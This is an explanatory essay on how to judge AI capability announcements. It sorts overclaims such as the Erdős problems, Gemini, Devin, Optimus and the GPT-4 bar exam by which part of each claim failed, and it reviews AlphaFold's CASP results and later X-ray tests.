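# Do publicized walk-backs justify broad distrust of AI capability announcements?

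## What is an AI capability announcement, and what does it mean to distrust one?

An AI capability announcement is a public statement, usually from the company that built an AI system, that the system can do or has done a specific task. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers then deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a newer model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points in the plane. This time, outside mathematicians had checked the proof before the announcement, and Bloom was one of the nine people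 who wrote a companion paper explaining it.

Anyone who decided in October to ignore OpenAI's mathematical claims would have missed a real result seven months later. Readers need a few terms to tell such cases apart. A capability claim is the main statement in an announcement. An overclaim is a capability claim that goes further than the evidence supports, and a walk-back is the public withdrawal or narrowing of a claim by the people who made it. Walk-backs have made many people suspicious of every announcement. A capability claim has several parts, and whether that suspicion is justified depends partly on which part failed.

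### The parts of a capability claim

An announcement usually makes several claims: that the result is correct, that it is new, that the system reached it under certain conditions and with limited human help, that the public can use the system or will be able to soon, and that the result matters for science, work or the future of AI. Any one of these can be false while the rest are true, so there is often no single answer to whether an announcement "held up".

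The ten solutions from October 2025 were correct, but other people had already published them. Correctness can be harder to confirm when the work is long and unfamiliar. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The company released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI conceded that the proof had not completed independent review, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). A computer check establishes that the proof reaches its formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

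How much a correct result shows about an AI tool depends on the test conditions. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that a tool's capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets and with how its users report the outcome, so tasks don't divide simply into those current tools can do and those they can't. OpenAI had just announced a gold-medal score at that olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduced the conditions that the company's researcher Alexander Wei gave: the students' time limits (two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each), no tools, no internet, and proofs in ordinary language.

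Announcements can easily leave out how many attempts a model made. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* described the common "best-of-n" strategy, in which a model writes several solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the system can recognise a good answer, the probability of success with *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem one time in five will therefore solve it about 59% of the time with four attempts and about 89% with ten. Both figures are accurate, but they describe different abilities and require different amounts of computation, and a reader who sees only the higher one will overrate the model.

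The amount of human help also varies, though companies tend to just say "autonomously", as OpenAI did for its geometry result. The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), describes the process more precisely in a footnote. The model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the exposition by working with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Tao was similarly careful in January 2026, when he wrote that AI had solved another Erdős problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt.

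A little help can make a proof much easier to find. In the companion paper, W. T. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is *k* bits long, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + *t*, since an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. By this measure, ten bits of guidance may save an expert from trying about a thousand possibilities. News that a problem has been solved is arguably a hint too. The Pioneer reported that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that two of the major prize problems had been resolved.

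The October 2025 claim was wrong about novelty. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution, but OpenAI's researchers took it to mean that none existed. Nobody can fully confirm that a result is new, because that would require checking everything ever published, and one overlooked paper can disprove the claim months later. Tao allowed for this in his January post. He wrote that, to the best of available knowledge, the new result was not in the literature, though similar results with similar proofs were. He added that for most earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, somebody had later found a published predecessor.

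A system may also do what its builder claims but be unavailable to the public. In a statement included in the forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei said that the olympiad model was experimental and that OpenAI would release nothing with the same mathematical ability for several months. The models behind the geometry and Navier–Stokes results were also internal. Lack of access matters less for a proof, because a competent reader can check it without the model, than for a test score, which outsiders have to take on trust if they cannot run the model.

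Of the claims in an announcement, those about what a result means are the least tied to evidence. After announcing the geometry proof, OpenAI argued that the same abilities would be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, and that AI was about to take "a very serious role" in research, including AI research. The outside mathematicians had checked the proof, but no one could have checked the forecast. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, had made the same distinction a year earlier in remarks that Willison (2025) reposted. He thought an olympiad gold was immensely impressive but denied that it made mathematics "solved", because contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years.

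### Walk-backs, debunkings and open disputes

Claims also fail in different ways. In October 2025 the claimants conceded. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, and the posts soon came down. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whose post had started the episode, later narrowed the claim in public, writing that he had been excited by how well GPT-5 could help researchers find their way through existing work. This was a walk-back in the full sense, because the larger claim was withdrawn and a smaller one replaced it.

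In a debunking, outsiders reject the claim and the claimant does not retract it. In *Erdosgate*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls a 2019 case in which OpenAI announced that a robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube. Marcus looked into it, concluded that the word was misleading, and says that the company refused to correct it. This is only his account, as is typical of debunkings. Without a concession on record, a reader has to judge the critic's case as well as the company's.

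The Navier–Stokes announcement was still in dispute in late September 2026. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians by then believed the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page manuscript nearly impossible to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it might advance the field after serious rewriting. There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for about a year, and Buckmaster's account of his conversations with OpenAI differs from Bubeck's. Because the disputes concerned the claim's meaning and the conduct around it, it would be a mistake to count the episode as an AI claim that collapsed, at least on what was known then.

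The distinction affects any count of failed announcements. Walk-backs are the easiest failures to count because the claimant has admitted them. But a company that corrects itself promptly will collect more walk-backs than one that never admits an error, so a list of walk-backs alone will make the more candid company look less reliable. It will also miss every overclaim the claimant never conceded. Counting open disputes as failures has the opposite problem, because it includes claims that may turn out to be correct.

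### How claims get tested

Many capability claims concern a score rather than a theorem, and five terms come up whenever people argue about scores.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. One example is *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, compiled it in August 2026. By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of them.

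Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites the argument in the book *AI Snake Oil* that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored well on bar exams partly because its training data probably included the questions. Epoch AI guards against contamination by comparing the dates of solutions with models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data ends). No model it had tested by late October had a published cutoff later than June 2026, and every known solution came after that. This check works for recent solutions, but it would not catch a proof that has sat unnoticed in an old journal, which is what misled OpenAI's researchers.

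In a held-out test, the developer does not see the items until the system has been run on them. For example, MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh competition problems, gave the 2025 olympiad questions to models released before the contest, so their developers could not have prepared for those questions.

Blind assessment adds a further safeguard. In CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, the organisers choose proteins whose measured structures nobody has yet published, so the entrants cannot know the answers, and the assessors score the predictions without knowing which team sent them. OpenAI's olympiad result had weaker protection because, although the questions were new, the company arranged the marking itself, with three former medallists as graders.

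A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system, an extreme example, ran about 10,000 copies of an agent at once for 88 hours, and the copies exchanged 2.7 million messages. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, so two honest testers using different harnesses can report different scores for the same model. Testers have good reason to publish their harnesses, as *FrontierMath Erdős* does for its benchmark.

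### Three strengths of distrust

People who say that they distrust AI announcements can mean quite different policies.

The most severe form of distrust treats an announcement as no evidence at all. It assumes that a company would be just as likely to make the announcement if the claim were false as if it were true. Few writers defend this position explicitly. Parmy Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, comes fairly close when she treats the October blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines is "looking ever fuzzier". But the false post is good evidence about how carefully OpenAI's staff checked their claims that weekend, and much weaker evidence about what its models would be able to do next. If the severe position is right, the claims that companies announce should prove true no more often than comparable claims they could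 have made but did not.

A milder policy is to discount every announcement until somebody outside the company has checked it. Marcus takes roughly this view of the October episode. He says that such an extraordinary claim "should have been vetted closely", and he blames those who believed it at once as well as those who posted it. A grader at the 2025 olympiad sets a stricter standard in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), arguing that consulting a few individual graders is very different from submitting work through channels that the contest's officials endorse, and that companies misrepresent their results when they call them "officially graded". The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that his organisation could not validate the methods, the computing power used or the extent of human involvement. Tao, quoted in the Australian newsletter The Sizzle, advised being wary of simple comparisons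 when the competing teams had chosen their own test methods.

Waiting for an outside check can take months, and some checks never come. It is also unclear what counts as a check. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, was released with a Lean version on the first day, and a reader could reasonably call it checked or unchecked. Waiting is worthwhile only if outside checks overturn a fair share of claims.

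The third policy sets the discount by the type of claim and the type of evidence. CFG broadly leans this way. It accepts that some scepticism is warranted, including the worry that companies tailor models to tests, but argues that many dismissive arguments go too far. It also gives more weight to controlled comparisons between AI systems and human experts than to benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* is a sharper example because it separates the parts of a single claim. It accepts that Google's Deep Think model did well at the 2025 olympiad but disputes that this was news, arguing that models available in March already had much of the necessary raw material. Tao also fits this policy. In the January post where he warned about earlier published solutions, he also called the new one a demonstration of a genuine increase in capability.

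This policy takes more work than the other two because the reader must figure out which part of an announcement is in doubt and what sort of evidence bears on it. The effort is worthwhile only if failures cluster in certain kinds of claim, for instance in claims about a result's novelty or meaning rather than in the result itself, or in scores that companies measured on their own rather than in proofs that anyone can read. If failures are spread evenly across all kinds of claim, the simpler rule of waiting for a check will work just as well.

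## What was false, and what was true, in the best-known overclaims?

The best-known overclaims are a good place to look for clusters of failure because journalists, rivals and specialists have examined them in detail and in public. Six of the most familiar date from 2023 to 2025. A seventh episode, over an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, is a dispute about credit, and the company has withdrawn nothing.

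### The ten Erdős problems

The October 2025 episode began with an accurate claim. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that Mehtaab Sawhney, then a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website when he came across problem 339, which seemed to him too approachable to still be open. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most *r* members. It asks whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all integers. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and its first answer pointed to a published solution.

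Bubeck publicised this on the weekend of 11 October. He wrote that the model was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" the problem (the quotation marks were his) by realising that somebody else had solved it 20 years earlier. Meanwhile, Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they gave the model the other open problems. According to eWeek, Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. That was still defensible, since the website did list the ten as open.

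The error came in the retelling. Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" and added that the problems had been open for decades. Bubeck had also published a bolder post that Friday, which Marcus says 100,000 people viewed. Bloom objected within hours, as did rivals such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called the episode "embarrassing". Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reported that Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's. Bubeck deleted his the next day and said that people had misunderstood him.

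Weil's explanation is plausible, because Sellke's wording was easy to misread. Bubeck's is harder to accept because, as The Decoder pointed out, he knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". In his defence, his post the previous weekend had explained exactly what the model was doing, and he later said he had meant the word "solved" in that post as a joke.

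Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, published a full account the following month. For every open problem on the website, they gave the model a link or a screenshot and told it to search for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They found ten complete solutions, partial progress on ten other problems (one fewer than the posts had claimed), and a correction to a misprint. The website listed 685 open problems at the end of October, so they found full solutions to roughly one in seventy, though nobody knows how many more solutions exist.

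Some of the ten would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search engine. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question, and it proves a more general theorem using different vocabulary. The solution to problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

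For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result in an older paper and supplied a missing step. The problem requires a graph of a certain kind in which any *m* vertices include nearly *m*/2 with no edges between them. The older paper showed only that any *m* vertices include at least (1 − ε)*m* that form a bipartite piece, meaning they split into two sides with no edges inside either. The step GPT-5 added is easy, though a search engine would not have supplied it. The larger side must contain at least half of those vertices, which is enough.

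Olson wrote at the time that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That understates what it did with problems 515 and 750, and it leaves out problem 848. Sawhney and Sellke say GPT-5 produced a new idea that, together with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's website, helped them settle that problem. Their account is not independent, because Sellke worked for OpenAI and Sawhney has since joined the company, but anyone can look up the old papers. The two mathematicians saw no invented references, though they found that the model overstated some of the partial results.

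The same collection describes how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, the model produced an elegant, correct proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. Unlike in the Erdős case, where the model cited its sources and people overlooked what that meant, GPT-5 gave no source here, and the two experts thought its proof was new. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

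The true part of the claim soon became useful. Bloom and Tao began posting failed searches on the website, so that people could be more confident a problem was open if several models had found nothing on it. By February 2026, according to Howlett, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search.

### Three demonstrations

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video in which Gemini seems to watch a person draw, hide objects and play games, and to comment in real time. A day later, Parmy Olson reported in Bloomberg that Google had admitted using still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a series of gestures, but a Google blog post showed that staff had given it pictures of the three hand positions together, with a hint that this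 was a game. The model could interpret the pictures, but it had not held the fluent spoken conversation that viewers thought they saw.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as the first AI software engineer and released a video that it said showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. About four weeks later the programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the job listing on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. The client had asked for instructions on how to run a piece of software on a cloud server, and Devin had done something else. Brown also showed that some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had created. Devin could still write, run and repair code over many steps. Three engineers at the research lab Answer.AI tried the commercial version and reported in January 2025 that it had succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks, which shows some real ability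 but far less than an engineer's.

Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Elon Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them, but not that people were controlling much of their behaviour remotely. Some guests guessed, and a voice from one robot told a guest that a human was assisting. Within days, a Morgan Stanley analyst and Bloomberg reported the remote operation, though Bloomberg added that the robots could walk under their own software. Tesla had no explicit statement to withdraw, because it had overclaimed by letting the audience assume the robots were more autonomous than they were.

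### A percentile and a set of new materials

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that percentile to figures that appeared to come from February sittings, which attract many people who failed the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it would rank at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. This objection is separate from the suspicion of contamination, and much of the result is still valid. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, though he questioned the marking of the essays, and the reported total of 298 out of 400 would pass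 comfortably. OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn the percentile.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, was an academic project, though some of its targets came from Google DeepMind's data. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Within weeks, outside chemists, among them Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, argued that it had made no new compounds. In their view, the automated analysis had misread the X-ray diffraction patterns that reveal how atoms are arranged, and many of the products were probably known compounds with their atoms in a less orderly arrangement. The *Author Correction* did not appear until 2026. Its manual re-analysis supported the lab's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported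 successes and left four inconclusive. It also redefined "novel" as new to the lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". The critics largely won on novelty, though they and the laboratory may still disagree about individual compounds.

The laboratory still runs through the night, with some human help. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a graduate student getting an alert when a rack jams or a sample spills.

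### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its model had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had used about 950 copies of Claude to search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. In 21 hours the agents narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, noted that the enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery was its arrangement with the repeats and a neighbouring gene for a second protein.

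Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said within days that his team had been studying the same systems for four years and had found the same arrangement more than a year earlier. He had not published the work but had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, supported part of this account, saying in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that "Many of us know about these systems." Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

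Both sides could be right about novelty. One of Claude's agents had searched the scientific literature for the pattern, but such a search cannot find an unpublished manuscript. The system could therefore be new to the literature but already familiar to specialists, and most readers would take "discovers" to mean a stronger kind of novelty.

Anthropic also used the word "autonomously", which is harder to assess. Its scientists supplied five example enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work, but thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had shaped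 the search more than the announcement implied. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

As of October 2026, the dispute was unresolved. The research had not passed peer review, nobody knew what the system does, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's material. The prompts and the agents' logs would help show how much direction the scientists gave. It is too early to count the announcement as an overclaim, let alone a walk-back.

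### Which parts failed

| Episode | Part that failed | What remained true | Who found the fault | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Novelty | GPT-5 found ten published solutions that Bloom did not know of | Thomas Bloom | Hours to the objection, about a day to the deletions |
| Gemini video, December 2023 | Conditions: still images, typed prompts, hints | The model could interpret the images | Parmy Olson | One day to Google's admission |
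| Devin, March 2024 | Correctness: the job done was not the job requested | Devin could write and repair code | Carl Brown | About four weeks to the critique; no known retraction |
| Optimus, October 2024 | Human help | The robots could walk under their own software | Guests, an analyst and Bloomberg | A few days to the reports |
| GPT-4 bar exam, March 2023 | Meaning: an unrepresentative comparison group | The multiple-choice score, and probably a pass | Eric Martínez | About a year to the published reanalysis; no known retraction |
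| A-Lab, November 2023 | Novelty, and the identification of four compounds | The re-analysis supported 36 compounds | Outside chemists | Weeks to the critique, over two years to the correction |
| Enzyme system, September 2026 | In dispute: novelty and human direction | An agent flagged a pattern that merits study | Mario Rodríguez Mestre | Days to the objection; no correction as of October 2026 |

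Leaving the enzyme case aside, two claims were wrong about novelty and two about the conditions or the amount of human help. The bar exam score came with a misleading comparison. Only the Devin claim was wrong mainly about whether the system had done the stated task, and even that demonstration showed a working program. In each case the ability was real, but the description made it sound newer, more independent or more impressive than it was. This fits the third policy, which discounts a claim according to which part of it is in doubt, although six cases are very few and someone else might classify them differently. For instance, Devin's video could also count as wrong about the conditions.

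Only the Erdős and A-Lab episodes ended in a full walk-back. Google explained how it had made its video, Tesla had made no explicit claim to retract, and outsiders debunked the other two. Corrections came fastest when anyone could check the claim against something public, such as a website or a video, and slowest when the evidence was specialised laboratory data.

These episodes don't establish a failure rate for AI capability announcements. People remember them because something went wrong, so the list would contain only failures however reliable companies were in general. Six overclaims would be 10% of 60 announcements but 1% of 600, and there is no agreed count of announcements.

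Including every announcement that caused a public controversy, whether or not it proved sound, would not solve the problem. Suppose 5% of announcements are overclaims, and half of the overclaims but only 1% of the sound announcements cause controversy. Out of 1,000 announcements, 25 overclaims and about 10 sound announcements would then be controversial. Someone who followed only the controversies would conclude that more than 70% of announcements were overclaims, when the true figure was 5%.

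A list of famous overclaims can also miss common failures. A person secretly steering a robot makes a good story and is easy for a journalist to explain. A company that reports the best of 50 attempts without disclosing the rest, or that tests a model on questions that were in its training data, may never attract attention, because outsiders would need the records to notice. The true rate of overclaiming may therefore be higher or lower than the publicity suggests.

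## Did the claim to predict protein structures hold up?

A fair record of AI announcements includes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as well as the overclaims. In November 2020 the organisers of CASP, the blind prediction contest, announced that a new version had come close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements on most of that year's proteins. Later tests have largely supported this result but have given less support to the popular summary that AI had "solved" protein folding.

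A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the amino acid sequence from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers purify the protein, get it to form crystals and work out the atoms' positions from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Scientists had determined about 170,000 structures in 50 years, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project as it focuses on Gemini*. A program that could compute the shape from the sequence would save much of that work.

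### How CASP tests a prediction

CASP has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories offer proteins whose structures they have not yet made public, and the organisers release only the amino-acid sequences. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit up to five models of each protein, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the models with the measured structure, knowing each group only by a number. Under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026), assessors can't compete in the part of the contest that they judge. The organisers publish all the models and scores.

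The 2020 round, CASP14, drew 97 groups from 19 countries, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). The assessors divided the proteins into 96 pieces for scoring and sorted the pieces by how closely they resembled structures that were already public. The hardest class contained 23 pieces, which had no detectable relatives among the known structures (Kinch, 2021).

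DeepMind trained AlphaFold on public structures, so the system might do well on a familiar type of protein by adapting the structure of a relative it had seen. The hardest class of targets offers the best protection against this subtle form of contamination, because a protein with no known relatives gives the system much less to copy. The targets as a whole were also fairly demanding. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a recently measured structure chosen at random would usually be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

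### What the score measures

CASP's main score is the GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". It uses one carbon atom, the alpha carbon, from each residue (each amino-acid unit in the chain). After laying the model over the measured structure, the assessors find the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 Å, and average the four percentages:

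GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a model places 120 of them within 1 Å, 160 within 2 Å, 180 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 100, so the score is their average, 82.5.

A very different model could get the same score. If 165 residues were almost exactly right and the other 35 were more than 8 Å out of place, all four percentages would be 82.5. That model would be excellent for most purposes but useless to a biologist who cared about those 35. The score also doesn't penalize small errors, so a model with every alpha carbon 0.9 Å out of place would get a perfect 100. Nor does it measure the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and often carry out the protein's chemistry.

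The organisers expect from experience that a model scoring above 50 will have the right overall fold. They treat about 90 as the practical ceiling because measured structures also contain errors.

### The results of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, and its original AlphaFold led the field. The trend line for the best models rose above 60 even on the hardest proteins, and CASP describes that year as the first in which most folds were correct. This was a major advance, but the models were still well short of experimental accuracy. By 2020, other groups' automatic servers, some of them open to the public, performed about as well as the best entries of 2018.

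For CASP14, DeepMind built an entirely different system, AlphaFold 2. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the company's own account, reports a median score of 92.4. Of the 92 protein domains they counted, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 and above 70 on 87. Both counts use the best of five models for each domain, but the models that DeepMind had ranked first in advance still averaged 88.0, so the high scores did not depend on choosing the best models afterwards.

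AlphaFold 2 outscored the other entrants by a wide margin. Another group scored higher on only four targets. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. CASP also ranks groups by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's result is above the average for a target. AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0 and the runner-up 90.8.

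AlphaFold 2's lead grew on proteins without relatives, though it should have shrunk if AlphaFold 2 had mainly been adapting known structures. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the entrants by TM-score, another measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 beat its strongest rival, the group led by David Baker, by 0.95 to 0.84 on the easiest class of proteins and by 0.84 to 0.61 on the hardest.

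The assessors were suspicious of group 427's results before they knew that the group was DeepMind. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* is a first-hand account by researchers who then entered an extra target, a receptor from a single-celled organism. They had X-ray data for the receptor but had not managed to work out its structure. Nobody else knew the structure either, so it could not have leaked. Group 427's model scored about 80 and the next best about 55.

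The company gave its system some human help, which the category it had entered permits. A researcher checked each prediction before submission. Almost all went in unaltered, and Jumper and colleagues describe the exceptions in detail. The most laborious was an enzyme of 2,180 residues, on which the system's first full-length attempt would have averaged 76.7 across nine domains. Staff predicted parts of the chain separately and fed the results back in as templates, which raised the average to 85.4. An improved version of AlphaFold later reached 86.5 without such help, though not as a blind entry. Readers could learn about the help from the researchers themselves, whereas viewers of the Gemini video had to rely on a journalist.

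### What "solved" meant

John Moult, who founded CASP, said in his closing remarks at the 2020 conference that the structure prediction problem was solved for single protein chains. The organisers were similarly careful in their paper, calling the results a solution to the "classical" folding problem, "at least for single proteins". The qualification matters because most proteins work with other proteins, DNA, RNA or small molecules. On complexes of several proteins, entrants in the same contest had made only slight progress since 2018.

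The slogan also used the word "folding" too loosely. AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein chain, but not how the chain reaches it. Some proteins also switch between several shapes, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. In 2022 Moore, Hendrickson and colleagues published a piece in *Science* titled "The protein-folding problem: not yet solved". Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, called AlphaFold's effect transformative but argued that the field still needed experiments.

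The disagreement is partly about what "the folding problem" means. If it means computing the final shape of a single protein from its sequence, the organisers had good grounds for their verdict. But a reader who took the verdict to mean that biologists no longer needed to measure proteins would have been badly misled.

The organisers also made the bolder, testable suggestion that some of the remaining disagreement between AlphaFold's models and the laboratory structures might be due to flaws in the laboratory structures. An assessor examined 105 residues in seven targets where the best models differed from the measured structure, and found that 64 were close to a point of contact between neighbouring molecules in the crystal. The crystal may have bent the protein there, in which case the model could be closer to the protein's natural shape.

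### Tests against X-ray data

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) used existing X-ray data to make electron density maps for 102 proteins. These maps show where the electrons in a crystal are. The researchers made them without using the structures other scientists had published, but with help from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

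The published structures fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Some of the gap came from gentle distortion across the whole molecule, but correcting for this raised the predictions' average correlation only to 0.67.

Two measurements of the same protein also differ, so the team used pairs of published structures in which the same protein had formed different kinds of crystal as a baseline. The typical difference was 0.6 Å within a pair and 1.0 Å between a prediction and a published structure. About 7% of AlphaFold's side chains were clearly incompatible with the data, compared with 2% in the paired structures. These errors were just as common among the 733 residues that the original papers had singled out for discussion, where a mistake would presumably matter most.

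AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score out of 100, and the errors tracked it closely:

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

These findings are compatible with the CASP scores. A backbone that is right to within 1 Å gets full marks on GDT_TS, and most of AlphaFold's backbones were that accurate. A chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein also needs the side chains, and with greater precision. The findings count against the idea that the predictions are generally better than the measured structures, at least as descriptions of a protein in a crystal. Crystal contacts can't explain the faulty side chains, because the team had excluded residues near those contacts.

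DeepMind had published its own estimates of AlphaFold's errors, and Terwilliger and colleagues found them broadly consistent with what they saw. This counts in the company's favour more than any single score, because users had been told roughly how often the system would be wrong. Users still need to check the confidence scores, however. In this sample 86% of residues scored above 90, but across all human proteins only 36% do. Many of the low-scoring stretches probably have no fixed shape to predict.

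Crystallographers have also tested AlphaFold's predictions by using them to work out structures from X-ray data. One way to do this is to start with an approximate model of the protein, which works only if the model closely resembles the real protein. *AlphaFold two years on* reports cases in which AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting models after every model based on known structures had failed.

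### After AlphaFold 2

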